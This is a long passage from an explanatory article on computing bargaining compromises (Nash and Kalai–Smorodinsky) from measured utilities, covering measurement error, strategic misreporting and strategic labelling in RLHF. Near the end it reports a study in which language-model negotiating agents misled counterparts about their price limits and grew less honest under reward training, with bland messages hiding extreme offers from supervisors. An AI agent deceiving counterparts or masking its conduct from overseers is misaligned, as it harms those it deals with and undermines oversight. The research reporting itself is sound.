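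A model given little information about Ana may fill the gaps with its default answers. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' answers differed from the person's own by an average of 25.2% of the scale, but from those the model gave with no information about the person by 17.5%. The twins gave more favourable answers about hiring by algorithm than their human counterparts did, and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. If Ana and Ben disagreed about using AI to screen job applicants, both twins' answers would probably be skewed towards using it, and so would the compromise computed from them.

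More information about a person can reduce this influence. With only demographics, Park and colleagues' simulations matched the uninformed model 75% of the time and the person 61% of the time. With interviews and survey answers, they matched the uninformed model 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time.

Checking whether a twin's choices are consistent could be a misleading test, as Zhou and Ackerman (2026) show in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities to the choices that seven models made between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. These utilities predicted 94.4% of the models' other choices. They then had the models write essays, translations and other texts for a competition, and told them that winning would bring about an outcome they had ranked either high or low.

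If the utilities had motivated the models, the models should have written better texts for the outcomes they ranked high. Judges preferred those texts 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well gave a figure of 76.8%, so they were able to write better texts.

Zhou and Ackerman measured the models' own preferences, not their estimates of other people's. Still, if a model's consistent choices don't predict what the model itself does in another task, they are weak evidence of what Ana would do. An analyst could ask her twin hundreds of questions about gambles and fit a utility curve almost perfectly to the answers, but only Ana's own choices can show whether the curve describes her preferences.

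### Using the estimate to ask fewer questions

A short interview could also start from a model's estimate. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite a method by M. Wang and colleagues that combines simulated choices with real ones and needed 25% to 80% less survey data in two conjoint studies. Chajewska and colleagues' program for choosing questions could begin with a language model's estimate instead of interviews with similar people.

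The program would need a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' answers varied less than people's answers for 154 of the 164 outcomes. If the program used that narrow range to measure its uncertainty about Ana's utilities, it would be too confident and stop asking her questions too soon.

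## How far do errors in the utilities move the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes?

An interviewer can stop early with little harm if more questions would hardly change the compromise. To see how much each kind of error matters, suppose Ana and Ben both value every hour equally (a = b = 1) and get nothing without an agreement, so each should get half of the system's time. The table shows Ana's share when an analyst has one number wrong.

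| The analyst's mistaken belief | Nash | KS |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's exponent is 0.9 | 47.4% | 48.2% |
| Ana's best outcome is worth 1.1 to her | 50% | 52.4% |
| Ana gets 0.1 without an agreement | 55% | 55% |

### Where these numbers come from

Ana's Nash share is a/(a + b). Its derivative with respect to a is b/(a + b)², which is 0.25 when a = b = 1. For the KS share, we can take logarithms of x^a = (1 − x)^b and differentiate with respect to a, which gives

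dx/da = −ln x / [a/x + b/(1 − x)].

At x = 0.5 this is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. A small error in Ana's exponent therefore moves the Nash share about 1.4 times as far as the KS share.

Suppose Ana's true exponent is 0.5, so that a quarter of the time is as good to her as a coin toss for all of it, but she tells the interviewer 30%. The fitted exponent is then ln 0.5/ln 0.3 = 0.576, which raises her Nash share from 33.3% to 36.5% and her KS share from 38.2% to 40.5%. The random error in a single interview, which gave exponents from 0.36 to 0.67, would put her Nash share between 26% and 40% and her KS share between 33% and 43%.

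An error in the utility of Ana's best outcome affects the KS solution but not the Nash solution. Suppose both people value every hour equally, and the analyst thinks Ana's best outcome is worth M when it is worth 1. If x is Ana's share of the hours, the KS condition is x/M = 1 − x, so x = M/(1 + M). If the analyst overestimates both people's best outcomes by the same percentage, the errors cancel.

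The disagreement point affects both rules. If the analyst thinks that Ana would get d without an agreement, the Nash solution maximizes (x − d)(1 − x), which gives her a share of x = (1 + d)/2. Under the KS rule, Ana can gain at most 1 − d, and so can Ben, because Ana would refuse anything below d. Their gains must therefore be equal, which gives Ana the same share. An error in her disagreement utility thus changes her share by half as much. But if the analyst includes outcomes Ana would refuse when finding Ben's best outcome, Ben's largest gain stays at 1 and Ana's KS share becomes 1/(2 − d). An error of 0.1 then gives her 52.6% instead of 55%.

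A curved utility can make an error in the disagreement point matter much more. If Ana's exponent is 0.5, the first 1% of the time is worth 0.1 to her. An analyst who wrongly believes she would keep that 1% without an agreement raises her Nash share from 33.3% to 37.4% and her KS share from 38.2% to 40.8%. With an exponent of 1, the same mistake would raise each share by only half a percentage point.

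### Errors that cancel

In this example, where neither person gets anything if they disagree, both solutions depend only on the ratio of a to b. Multiplying a and b by the same positive number leaves the Nash outcome, a/(a + b), unchanged. It also leaves the KS outcome unchanged, because it raises both sides of x^a = (1 − x)^b to the same power, and the same x still solves the equation.

Probability weighting does exactly this when the interviewer asks for certainty equivalents. Suppose Ana treats a chance p as w(p), and names the share c as her certainty equivalent for a chance p of all the time. Then c^a = w(p), but the analyst sets the exponent to ln p/ln c, which equals

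a × ln p / ln w(p).

The error is a factor that depends only on the odds in the question. If Ana and Ben distort probabilities in the same way and answer questions about the same odds, this factor cancels, even if their true exponents differ.

But if the interviewer asks Ana about a 50% chance and Ben about a 90% chance, the typical distortions estimated by Tversky and Kahneman multiply Ana's exponent by 0.80 and Ben's by 0.31. Even if both value every hour equally, Ana would then get a 72% share under the Nash rule and 66% under the KS rule. An adaptive interviewer, which chooses each question based on the last answer, can easily create this problem. Asking everyone at least one question with the same odds would help to detect it.

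### Which part of the curve matters?

A more risk-averse bargainer gets less under both rules when the agreement itself involves no risk. Rausser and Simon show that this can reverse if risk aversion is compared over all outcomes except a range near disagreement, however small.

Suppose Ana's exponent is 0.9 and Ben's is 1. Another user, Cleo, gets 99% of her possible utility from the first 1% of the time and the remaining 1% at a steady rate from the rest. Cleo is neutral towards gambles on shares above 1%, and Ana is slightly averse to them. An interviewer who asks only about those shares will conclude that Cleo is less cautious than Ana, and so expect her to do better against Ben. But Ana would get 47% of the time under Nash and 48% under KS, while Cleo would get 1% under both, because she would lose almost all her utility without an agreement and gain very little from a larger share.

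Rausser and Simon prove that such reversals can occur however small the excluded range is, but not when nothing is excluded. This makes the relation between risk aversion and bargaining strength discontinuous. The solutions in their model are still continuous, so the computed outcome is close to the correct one if the fitted curve is close enough to the true one at every share. *On the Actual Inefficiency of Efficient Negotiation Methods* (2012) also states that the Nash solution is continuous in the parties' utilities and in the status quo from which they bargain.

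Continuity alone doesn't tell us how far a given error can move the outcome, but we can calculate a bound for a simple case. Suppose Ana and Ben both value every hour equally, but the analyst fits Ana a concave curve from 0 to 1 that is at most ε too high. The Nash solution always gives her a fitted utility of at least one-half. If it gave her less, her best outcome would more than double her fitted utility, so a lottery with a small chance of that outcome would have a higher product of utilities. Her true utility, which equals her share x, is therefore at least 0.5 − ε. At the KS solution, her fitted utility equals Ben's utility of 1 − x. Since her fitted utility is at most x + ε, her share is at least (1 − ε)/2. An error of at most 0.04 therefore reduces her share from one-half by at most four percentage points under Nash and two under KS.

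Cleo's curve would be 0.98 too high for someone who values every hour equally. The interviewer can't detect this from gambles on shares above 1%, because those answers determine only the curve's shape there, not its height above the utility of disagreement.

The Nash solution depends on the ratio u′(x)/u(x), which is how fast Ana's utility rises at the solution divided by her total gain there. If the fitted curve is concave and gives the correct ratio at the correct share, the outcome is right even if the rest of the curve is wrong. Rausser and Simon also show that her aversion to risks over outcomes worse than the solution is enough to make her a weaker Nash bargainer. An interviewer with time for only a few questions should therefore ask about the range between no agreement and the likely compromise. For the KS solution, the interviewer also needs to learn how much Ana values the compromise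 relative to her best outcome.

### Plans that can't be divided

When people choose between separate plans, a small error in the utilities may have no effect or may change which plan is chosen. Suppose Ana and Ben can choose Ana's project, Ben's project, or one of two joint plans. The gains below are fractions of the most each person could gain.

| Option | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Product | Lower gain |
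|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.250** | **0.50** |
| Plan 2 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.25 |
| Ana's project | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben's project | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the analyst measures Ben's gain from plan 2 as 0.30 instead of 0.25, plan 2's product rises to 0.27 and it wins. Adding the same 0.05 to Ana's gain from plan 2 raises the product to 0.2375, and plan 1 still wins. An error e in a gain g changes the logarithm of the product by ln(1 + e/g), or roughly e/g, so an error of a given size matters most for whoever gains least. If all four gains from the joint plans have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the Nash rule picks plan 2 about a quarter of the time.

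Without lotteries, the natural version of the KS rule picks the option where the person who gets the smaller fraction of their best possible gain gets the most. Ben's gain from plan 2 would have to double before this rule chose it. But the KS rule isn't always less sensitive to errors than the Nash rule. If plan 2 gave Ben 0.48, an error of 0.03 could change the KS choice, while the Nash choice would still be plan 2.

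Lotteries would make the error matter much less. With the correct numbers, the Nash solution is a lottery with a 66.7% chance of plan 2 and a 33.3% chance of Ben's project. The error in Ben's gain raises the chance of plan 2 to 71.4%. Under the KS rule, the error raises it from 60.6% to 62.5%. Even if Ana and Ben would rather not draw lots, comparing the results with and without lotteries can show whether a sudden change of plan reflects a large difference or a near tie.

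### Random errors may not average out

Even when a company computes thousands of compromises, random errors can favour some people over others in the long run. Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017) give an example in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*. They had in mind a divorcing couple who can take one contested item to court, where the decision is random, before dividing everything else, but the mathematics is the same if an analyst misjudges the disagreement point at random.

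In the example, the first person's utility x can be at most 1, and the second person's can be at most 1 − x/2. Without an agreement, they get 0.2 and 0.1 (the disagreement point). The Nash solution is (1, 0.5), and the Kalai–Smorodinsky (KS) solution is about (0.733, 0.633). Kapeller and Steinerberger move the disagreement point a small distance ε in a random direction. On average, the first person's Nash utility falls by about 0.35ε, while her KS utility falls by 0.115ε². If ε is 0.1, she loses 0.035 under Nash and about 0.001 under KS.

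The Nash loss occurs because she already has the most she can get, so errors against her reduce her utility and errors in her favour can't make up for it. On the sloping part of the frontier, her Nash utility is 1 − dB + dA/2, which is exactly 1 at this disagreement point. If the disagreement point put the solution well inside the sloping part, small errors would cancel on average under Nash too.

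Individual KS outcomes also move more than the average does. An error of 0.1 in the first person's disagreement utility raises or lowers her KS utility by about 0.045. If Ana has only one dispute, she can't rely on these changes averaging out.

### Do errors matter more than the choice of rule?

Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, calculates how far apart two bargaining solutions can be. When utilities are scaled so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1), the largest possible straight-line distance between the Nash and KS outcomes is √5/6, or about 0.37.

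To see why, let the KS solution be (t, t) and the Nash solution (p, q), with p below t and q above it. Two conditions limit how far apart they can be:

- No lottery can improve the Nash product, so t/p + t/q is at most 2.
- The line from (p, q) to (1, 0) lies inside the feasible set, so it can't pass above the efficient point (t, t). This means that q/(1 − p + q) is at most t.

Since q can't exceed 1, the distance is largest when t = 2/3, p = 1/2 and q = 1. This is the earlier example in which only Ana likes a newly discovered use for the system.

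We can use the same distance to judge measurement errors. When Ana's exponent is 0.5 and Ben's is 1, the Nash and KS solutions are 0.06 apart, but random error in one interview moves the Nash outcome by about 0.09 in either direction, measured in their true utilities. For Ana and Ben, a second interview may therefore be more useful than a debate about which rule to use. In Steinerberger's extreme case, the choice of rule matters more than an error of this size.

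A designer who can't decide between Nash and KS could use the *continuous Raiffa solution*, which is never more than about 0.21 from Nash or 0.19 from KS. It starts at the disagreement point and raises both people's utilities in tiny steps, each in proportion to the most that person could still gain. In the extreme case it gives about (0.6, 0.8). This compromise limits the effect of the choice of rule, but it doesn't correct errors in the utilities. Maximizing the sum of the scaled utilities can give an outcome as far as 0.71 from both Nash and KS, because a tiny advantage for one person can give that person everything.

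### Computing with ranges

An analyst may prefer to give Ana's exponent as a range, such as 0.4 to 0.6. If Ben's exponent is 1, Ana's correct Nash share is then between 28.6% and 37.5%.

One way to handle uncertain utilities is to use the lowest utility each person might have. *Robust Market Equilibria with Uncertain Preferences* (Murray, Kroer and colleagues, 2019) does this for people who divide many items and value a bundle at the sum of its items' values. Each person has a set of possible valuations, and the method maximizes the product of everyone's worst-case utilities. The resulting division is also what people would buy with equal budgets of artificial currency if they judged each bundle by its worst case.

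Murray and colleagues prove that nobody can prefer another person's bundle to their own by more than 2w, where w is the largest total difference between two of a person's possible valuations. If Ana has 100 points to spread over the items and her plausible sets of answers differ by at most 10 points in total, she could envy Ben by up to 20 points. They also tested the method on film ratings from 200 people, and found that allowing for uncertainty lowered the ordinary Nash product less than ignoring uncertainty lowered the worst-case product. But the test didn't compare either allocation with people's true valuations, and real errors will seldom all be as bad as possible.

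Worst-case utilities can also favour the person the analyst knows least about. For any share x between 0 and 1, x^a is smallest when a is largest, so the method uses 0.6, the top of Ana's range, as her exponent. This gives her a 37.5% share of the time, instead of the 33.3% she would get with the exponent in the middle of her range. If her range were wider, from 0.3 to 0.7, she would get 41%.

Minimax regret doesn't favour her in this way. *Cooperative Negotiation in Autonomic Systems using Incremental Utility Elicitation* (2012) uses it to divide resources among several parties when only upper and lower bounds on their utilities are known. For Ana and Ben, we can measure regret as the percentage by which the Nash product falls short of its maximum, so that the units of utility cancel. If Ana gets 33.1% of the time, the regret is equal at both ends of her range, at only 0.7%.

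With a 1% tolerance for this regret, the stopping rule in *RIGA* (2023) would end Ana's interview while her correct share could still be anywhere in a range nine percentage points wide. The product is nearly flat around its maximum, because what one person loses the other gains. A stopping rule for bargaining should therefore also limit how much each person's own share or utility could still change.

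*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on regret alone. A small regret for one set of options may become large when the options change, whereas accurate weights remain useful. If we scale a person's true weights u and estimated weights û so that their squares sum to 1, the regret over all such directions is

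1 − u·û = |u − û|²/2.

To get within 0.1 of the true weights, the interviewer has to reduce this regret to 0.005.

The analyst could also average the logarithm of the Nash product over the possible utilities. Changing the unit for one version of Ana's utilities only adds a constant to this average, so the result stays the same. If the analyst averaged the product instead, the result would depend on the units chosen. If Ana's exponent is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, the average logarithm is the same as for an exponent of 0.5, and she gets 33.3%. In 1972, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten extended Nash's axioms to bargainers who are unsure of each other's preferences, which led to a similar formula that weights each possible type of person by its probability. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) uses their approach. Averaging is simple, but it needs believable probabilities,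 which an overconfident digital twin won't provide.

### Can past bargains check the utilities?

If Ana and Ben have divided the system's time before, an analyst might check the fitted utilities against the split they agreed on. Suppose Ana got 40%. That split is the Nash solution if her exponent is two-thirds, Ben's is 1 and both get nothing without an agreement. It is also the Nash solution if both exponents are 1 and, without an agreement, Ana would get nothing and Ben would get 0.2.

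Chiappori, Donni and Komunjer (2011), in *Learning From a Piece of Pie*, prove that whatever utilities we assume, any division fits the Nash solution for some disagreement point. If each person would have got the same utility without an agreement as they get from the division, there is no other division that both would accept. The same argument works for Kalai–Smorodinsky and any other rule that leaves nobody worse off than at disagreement. We therefore can't learn anything about the utilities from observed bargains if we know nothing about the disagreement point.

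Earlier tests avoided the problem by assuming that utility is proportional to money. With a sum y to divide and disagreement payments of r₁ and r₂, the Nash solution then gives the first person (y + r₁ − r₂)/2. If the data don't fit this formula, either Nash's rule or the assumption about utility could be wrong.

Chiappori and colleagues show that weaker assumptions can be enough. Suppose the disagreement utilities don't depend on the amount to be divided, and each person has some characteristic that affects only their own utilities. Under Nash's rule, both people then gain when the amount grows, and there are limits on how the two characteristics can jointly affect the division. In one of their examples, the logarithm of the ratio between the shares must be a sum of two terms, one for each characteristic.

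Passing this test wouldn't show that people followed Nash's rule, because maximizing the sum of utilities or equalizing gains can produce the same data with different utilities. The KS solution isn't one of these interchangeable rules. With stronger assumptions, such as a variable for each person that changes their disagreement utility but not their utility from an agreement, an analyst can also recover cardinal utilities from the divisions. This method requires no gambles, but it assumes that people bargain as Nash's rule predicts. The analyst could compare these utilities with the ones from interviews.

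Real data are usually more limited. *On the consistency of data with bargaining theories* (Chambers and Echenique, 2014) examines whether any increasing, concave utilities could explain a finite list of divisions of money. If everyone always gets nothing without an agreement, the Nash solution, maximizing the sum of utilities and maximizing the lowest utility all make the same testable prediction, that everyone's amount rises when the total rises. Suppose Ana and Ben split $10 as $4 and $6, and later split $20 as $9 and $11. All three rules can explain this, even with the same pair of utility functions. If Ana's amount fell to $3 when the total rose to $20, none of the rules could explain it.

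Bargains with different disagreement points are more informative. In each one, Nash's rule requires both people to have the same ratio of marginal utility to total gain. Chambers and Echenique turn this requirement into a system of equations and inequalities, and the data fit Nash's rule only if some utility levels and marginal utilities satisfy them all. An analyst who already has utilities from interviews can put them into the same system.

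If Ana and Ben's past agreements don't match the computed ones, the reason would still be hard to identify. The interviewer may have measured their utilities badly, or Ana and Ben may have bargained over something the utilities leave out, such as what each considered fair. Roth and Malouf's players departed from the Nash prediction once they knew both prizes, even though their utilities were known.

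## What happens when people or their AI agents misreport their utilities?

Ana may also lie to the interviewer. If neither she nor Ben gets anything without an agreement, her Nash share is a/(a + b), which rises with the exponent a she reports. Suppose her true exponent is 0.5 and Ben's is 1. If she is honest, she gets 33.3% of the system's time. If she claims an exponent of 0.8, she gets 44.4%, and if she claims 1, she gets half. The last lie is easy to keep consistent, because a person with an exponent of 1 values every gamble at its average share.

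### Hiding an attitude to risk

Everybody knows that Ana and Ben prefer more time to less, so they can only lie about how their utility curves bend. Suppose the interviewer accepts only concave curves, which rules out claims to like risk. The highest exponent Ana can report is then 1, and this is her best report whatever Ben reports. The same is true of Ben, so they split the time evenly whatever their true utilities are.

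*Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) shows that when people divide a single good using the Nash solution, each does best to report a linear utility. Yakar Kannai had shown in 1977 that with several goods, if everyone knows how each person ranks the possible bundles, each person does best to report the least concave utility that fits their ranking. For a single good, the same misreport works under the KS solution, which favours whoever seems to have the smaller fraction of their maximum gain. When utilities are scaled from 0 to 1, a straight line is the lowest concave curve, so reporting one makes a person's fraction look as small as possible.

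If people lie in this way, the designer gains nothing by asking about gambles. The designer could divide a single good evenly without asking anything, and would need only people's rankings to divide several goods. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, works through a case with the same exponents as Ana's and Ben's and describes the even split as biased towards the person who was able to lie. But if Ana's curve bends only because she dislikes gambling, the even split may be fairer than the result of honest reports.

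Gómez then lets people claim to like risk. If the reported curves don't produce a convex feasible set, a coin toss decides who gets everything. Neither person has a single best report any more, but there are many *equilibria*, pairs of reports in which neither person can gain by changing only their own. Ana's share can be anything from 25% to 50%, and committing first helps. If Ben commits first to reporting that 75% of the time is only as good to him as a coin toss for all of it, Ana can't do better than the remaining 25%.

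### Hiding tastes as well

Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing daytime hours and storage, and can split both. Out of 100 points, Ana gives 85 to the hours and 15 to the storage, while Ben gives 40 to the hours and 60 to the storage. If Ana knows Ben's values, she can claim hers are almost the same. The table shows what each person gets, measured in their true points.

| | Nash | KS |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | Ana 85, Ben 60 | Ana 68, Ben 68 |
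| Ana claims Ben's values | Ana 87.5, Ben 50 | Ana 87.5, Ben 50 |

Ana's false report makes the two seem to want the same things, so both rules give each of them about 50 reported points. She exaggerates the value of the hours very slightly, so she gets all the hours and about a sixth of the storage. If Ben instead copies Ana's values while she is honest, she gets 50 points and he gets 76 by his true values.

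*Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) connects such lies to an artificial market. Both people get the same budget of play money, and neither can buy more of a good than exists. Prices are set so that their preferred purchases exactly use up the goods. Sobel proved that any outcome of this market under people's true utilities is also an equilibrium of the reporting game. In the example, these outcomes range from 87.5 points for Ana and 50 for Ben to 50 for Ana and 76 for Ben.

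The theorem covers both the Nash and the KS solution, so the choice between them doesn't change this set of outcomes. Measuring cardinal utilities doesn't change it either, because what people buy depends only on how they rank the bundles they can afford. People may still reach other outcomes, because the game has other equilibria. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, warns that lying can produce outcomes that are worse for everyone than another feasible outcome.

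Kıbrıs extends the market result to people who trade things they already own, and to public goods, which everyone uses together. The result holds for any efficient rule that leaves nobody worse off than without an agreement. Suppose Ana and Ben have $100 each and can pay for a shared privacy service. At any price, Ana would spend 30% of her money on it and Ben 10%. In the corresponding market outcome, they buy $40 of the service, and Ana pays 75 cents of each dollar. They reach this outcome in the equilibrium where Ana claims that every dollar of the service is worth exactly 75 cents to her, and Ben claims 25 cents.

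The converse, that straight-line reports in equilibrium always lead to a market outcome, requires more assumptions. With public goods, Kıbrıs assumes that people always prefer having some of every good to lacking any one good. Without this assumption, the converse can fail even for two people.

An honest person has some protection. Suppose each person's utility runs from 0 without an agreement to 1 for their best outcome, either person can be given everything, and lotteries are allowed. Then both rules give each person at least half of their highest reported utility, so Ana's lies can't push Ben below 50 points if he tells the truth.

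### False ideal points and disagreement points

This protection disappears under the KS solution if Ana can invent a best outcome. Suppose both people value every hour equally, but Ana claims that some other use of the system is worth M times as much to her as all of its time. If the analyst includes that claim in the ideal point without adding the outcome to the feasible set, her share becomes M/(1 + M), or 75% when M = 3. If Ben makes a similar claim, only the ratio of the two claims matters, so each has a reason to outbid the other. Concavity limits the exponents they can report, but these claims have no upper limit.

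The lie no longer helps if the outcome is real and the analyst includes it in the feasible set. Suppose Ana's named use is truly worth no more to her than all of the time, and gives Ben nothing. If she claims it is worth twice as much, both solutions yield a coin toss between that use and giving Ben all the time. Her true expected utility is one-half, the same as without the lie. A designer can therefore discourage such claims by counting only outcomes that the system could actually be told to produce.

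Under both rules, people can raise their share by lying about the disagreement point. When both people value every hour equally, Ana can raise her share from 50% to 60% by falsely claiming that she could keep 20% of the time without an agreement. But if both people exaggerate too much, such as Ana claiming 60% and Ben claiming 50%, the analyst will conclude that they have nothing to gain from an agreement.

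### Strategic labelling in AI training

People who compare a chatbot's responses can also misreport their preferences to try to influence its training. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who each have their own weights for the features of a response. A training method is *strategyproof* if no labeller can gain by answering as someone with different weights would. The version of Zhong and colleagues' method that maximizes average reward is not strategyproof.

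In one of their examples, Ana cares only about detail and Ben only about brevity. Response A scores ½ for both detail and brevity, while response B scores ¾ for detail and 0 for brevity. If both answer honestly, A has the higher total utility. If Ana pretends to dislike brevity as much as she likes detail, her reported utility for A drops to 0 and B wins. Her true utility rises from ½ to ¾, and Ben's falls from ½ to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic labeller can make the trained policy almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

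Preventing all such lies can greatly reduce average utility. With k labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility in the worst case, however much data it has. The proof uses the theorem that a voting rule with three or more possible outcomes either lets some voter gain by lying or always follows the same voter. A strategyproof method must therefore follow one person, even when everyone else wants the opposite, or choose between two fixed options, even when both are nearly worthless.

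Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore accept that labellers will have a small incentive to lie. Their method estimates each labeller's weights separately and takes the median weight for each feature. To allow for uncertainty, it considers every set of weights that fits the data and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those sets. If three people's weights for brevity are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the median is 0.5. If the third person claims a weight of 5, the average rises from 0.53 to 1.9 but the median stays at 0.5.

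With enough varied comparisons, the most that anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per labeller. This guarantee holds only if designers can adjust the average level of each feature independently, which may be unrealistic because more detailed responses are usually also longer. A median also ignores a minority with very strong preferences. With only Ana and Ben, the usual median is the average, so it offers no protection against lying.

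### Counting only the direction of a preference

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, approach the problem through a model's effects on people. They summarize these effects in an *impact vector*:

ψ = average of (p − ½) × α.

Here α lists how two responses differ on each feature, p is the chance that the model picks the first response, and the average is over all the questions the model will face. A person's gain over a model that picks at random is the sum of each of their weights times the matching entry of ψ.

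Suppose the model always faces the same choice, between a response that is 2 units faster and one that is 1 unit more private, and picks the faster one 80% of the time. The impact vector is 0.3 × (2, −1) = (0.6, −0.3). If Ana gives both features a weight of 1, she gains 0.3. If Ben gives speed a weight of 1 and privacy a weight of 3, he loses 0.3.

Ordinary training on noisy comparisons rewards exaggeration. Honest answers are partly random, so anyone can appear to care more by answering less randomly. Suppose Ana, answering honestly, would pick one response over another 73% of the time. If she picks it every time instead, and she and Ben supply equal numbers of answers, the trained model becomes about 13 percentage points more likely to choose it.

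Wojtowicz and colleagues remove this incentive by recording only which response each person prefers on each question. More votes for a response can make the model more likely to choose it, but a vote gets no extra weight when the voter cares more. Ana's vote on a question affects only that question, so it is always best for her to vote for the response she prefers.

The simplest such rule follows a randomly chosen person on each question, and a single trained model can match its average effect on everyone. The rule ignores how much people care, so it can lose almost all of the achievable utility when a few people care strongly and the majority only slightly. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured the loss on four sets of real choices:

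| Choices about | Loss compared with the highest total utility | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Chatbot responses | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The margin is the difference between the shares of people on the two sides, so a margin of 0.66 is a split of 83% to 17%. The loss was larger where people disagreed more. The food data come from 19 participants in WeBuildAI.

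These percentages depend on comparing utilities between people. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated each person's weights with the BTL model, so a person who answers more consistently counts for more in the total. The trolley figure is less reliable than the others because the fitted weights correctly predicted only 60% of the other choices people made.

The possible impact vectors form a convex set, so an analyst could also look for the one with the largest Nash product, with random answers as the disagreement point. Ana would then gain nothing by multiplying all her weights by ten, because the Nash solution doesn't depend on the unit in which her utility is measured. But she could still gain by changing the weights' proportions, as she did with the hours and the storage.

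### AI agents that bargain for someone

Ana might send an AI agent to negotiate for her, and the agent may lie even if she didn't ask it to. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five language models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, haggle over groceries. Each buyer had a maximum acceptable price and each seller had a minimum. These limits set the disagreement point, and the Nash solution is the price halfway between the two limits.

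GPT-5.2, one of the five bargaining models, also rated how honest the agents were about their own limits. The scale ran from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful), where 2 meant withholding information without misleading. When only one side knew both limits, that side's average ratings were between 1.0 and 1.3. One seller with a limit of $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price with a small markup.

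The misleading claims didn't benefit the side that made them. In theory, the better-informed side should get most of the gains from trade, but that side got less than half with each of the five models. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both buyer and seller and only the seller knew both sides' limits, the seller got 29% of the gains.

Training made the agents better at bargaining and less honest. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with its share of the gains as the only reward. Training it as a buyer who knew both sides' price limits lowered prices by about 45% of the gap between those limits and lowered its honesty rating by 0.35. Training it as a seller lowered the rating by up to 0.72. In one case, the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average by trading.

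When one model trained against itself as both buyer and seller, prices favoured the seller and fewer negotiations ended in a deal. In some conditions this destroyed up to 14% of the possible gains. The agents' messages stayed bland while their offers became more extreme, so a supervisor who read only the messages could miss the change. The experiments used cheap goods and relied on a language model's ratings, but nobody had rewarded the agents for deception.

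AI agents may misreport their utilities even under a rule that rewards honesty. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested two models in an auction where bidding one's true value is the best strategy. One model did so in all 30 trials. The other usually bid close to its true value but matched it exactly in only 3.3% of trials.

### Checks, payments and penalties

Albayaydh and Zhao also propose software that checks agents' messages against the rules of the negotiation before delivering them. This software can stop an invalid offer, but it can't verify that a stated utility is true. Some other inputs to a bargain are easier to verify. A designer can read the contract that applies if the parties don't agree, or test whether the system can do what Ana describes, but nobody else can observe how her utility curve bends.

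An interviewer could penalize misreporting by sometimes acting on a person's answer directly. Suppose the interviewer asks Ana which guaranteed share of the time is as good as a coin toss for all of it. With some probability, the interviewer then cancels the bargain and applies the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, drawing a share at random and giving Ana that share if it exceeds her answer, or the coin toss if it doesn't. If her answer affected only this procedure, the truth, 25%, would be her best answer.

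But her answer also affects her Nash share. If the interviewer cancels the bargain half the time and Ben reports an exponent of 1, Ana still does best to claim 50%, the highest answer a concave curve allows. Even if the interviewer cancels it 90% of the time, her best answer is 31%. A small lie barely hurts her in the real gamble, while each extra percentage point she claims raises her share of the bargain.

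Designers could also charge people for the losses their reports cause others. If Ana's report takes away an hour that Ben values at $20, she pays $20. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several methods for AI training that use such payments, but think payments are often impractical. Designers also usually pair these payments with rules that maximize total value in money, which favours the rich.

*Scoring rules* reward forecasters for accuracy in a way that makes it best to state their true probabilities. They work because a forecast can be checked against whether the event happens. Reported utilities can be checked only against the person's own later choices. If the interviewer scored Ana on how well her reported utilities predicted those choices, she could choose in line with her lie whenever she would lose less by doing so than she gained from the bargain.

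Inferring utilities from past behaviour avoids this problem only if Ana acted before she knew how her choices would be used. Once she knows, the protection depends on how hard the behaviour is to fake. To exaggerate her need for the system, she might have to spend hours on it that she would rather spend elsewhere. But she could signal a strong preference with almost no effort by answering quickly. An AI agent using the system on her behalf could also build up a long record of false demand with little effort from her.

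## Can a compromise be computed with less than cardinal utilities?

If a rule used only people's rankings, Ana couldn't gain by lying about how her utility curve bends, and she could skip most of the interview. But the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proved in 1969 that, for two people, no reasonable rule of this kind exists if it works from a plot of utilities, as the Nash and KS solutions do.

### Shapley's result for two people

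A rule is *ordinally invariant* if the chosen outcome stays the same when we replace anyone's utilities with others that preserve their ranking. Let x be Ana's share of the time, and compare two ways of describing the same rankings:

| | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| First description | x | 1 − x |
| Second description | x² | 1 − x² |

Ana and Ben each prefer more time in both descriptions, so their rankings don't change. The two utilities always sum to 1, so both descriptions produce the same plot, a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) with the disagreement point at (0, 0). A rule that uses only the plot has to pick the same point both times. If that point is (½, ½), Ana gets half the time under the first description and 71% under the second. Her share also changes at every other point on the line except the two ends, where one person gets everything.

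Safra and Samet sketch the general proof in *An Ordinal Solution to Bargaining Problems with Many Players*. Only four points stay fixed under such changes: the two ends; the disagreement point, which wastes the whole gain; and the ideal point, which cannot be reached.

### Why three people are different

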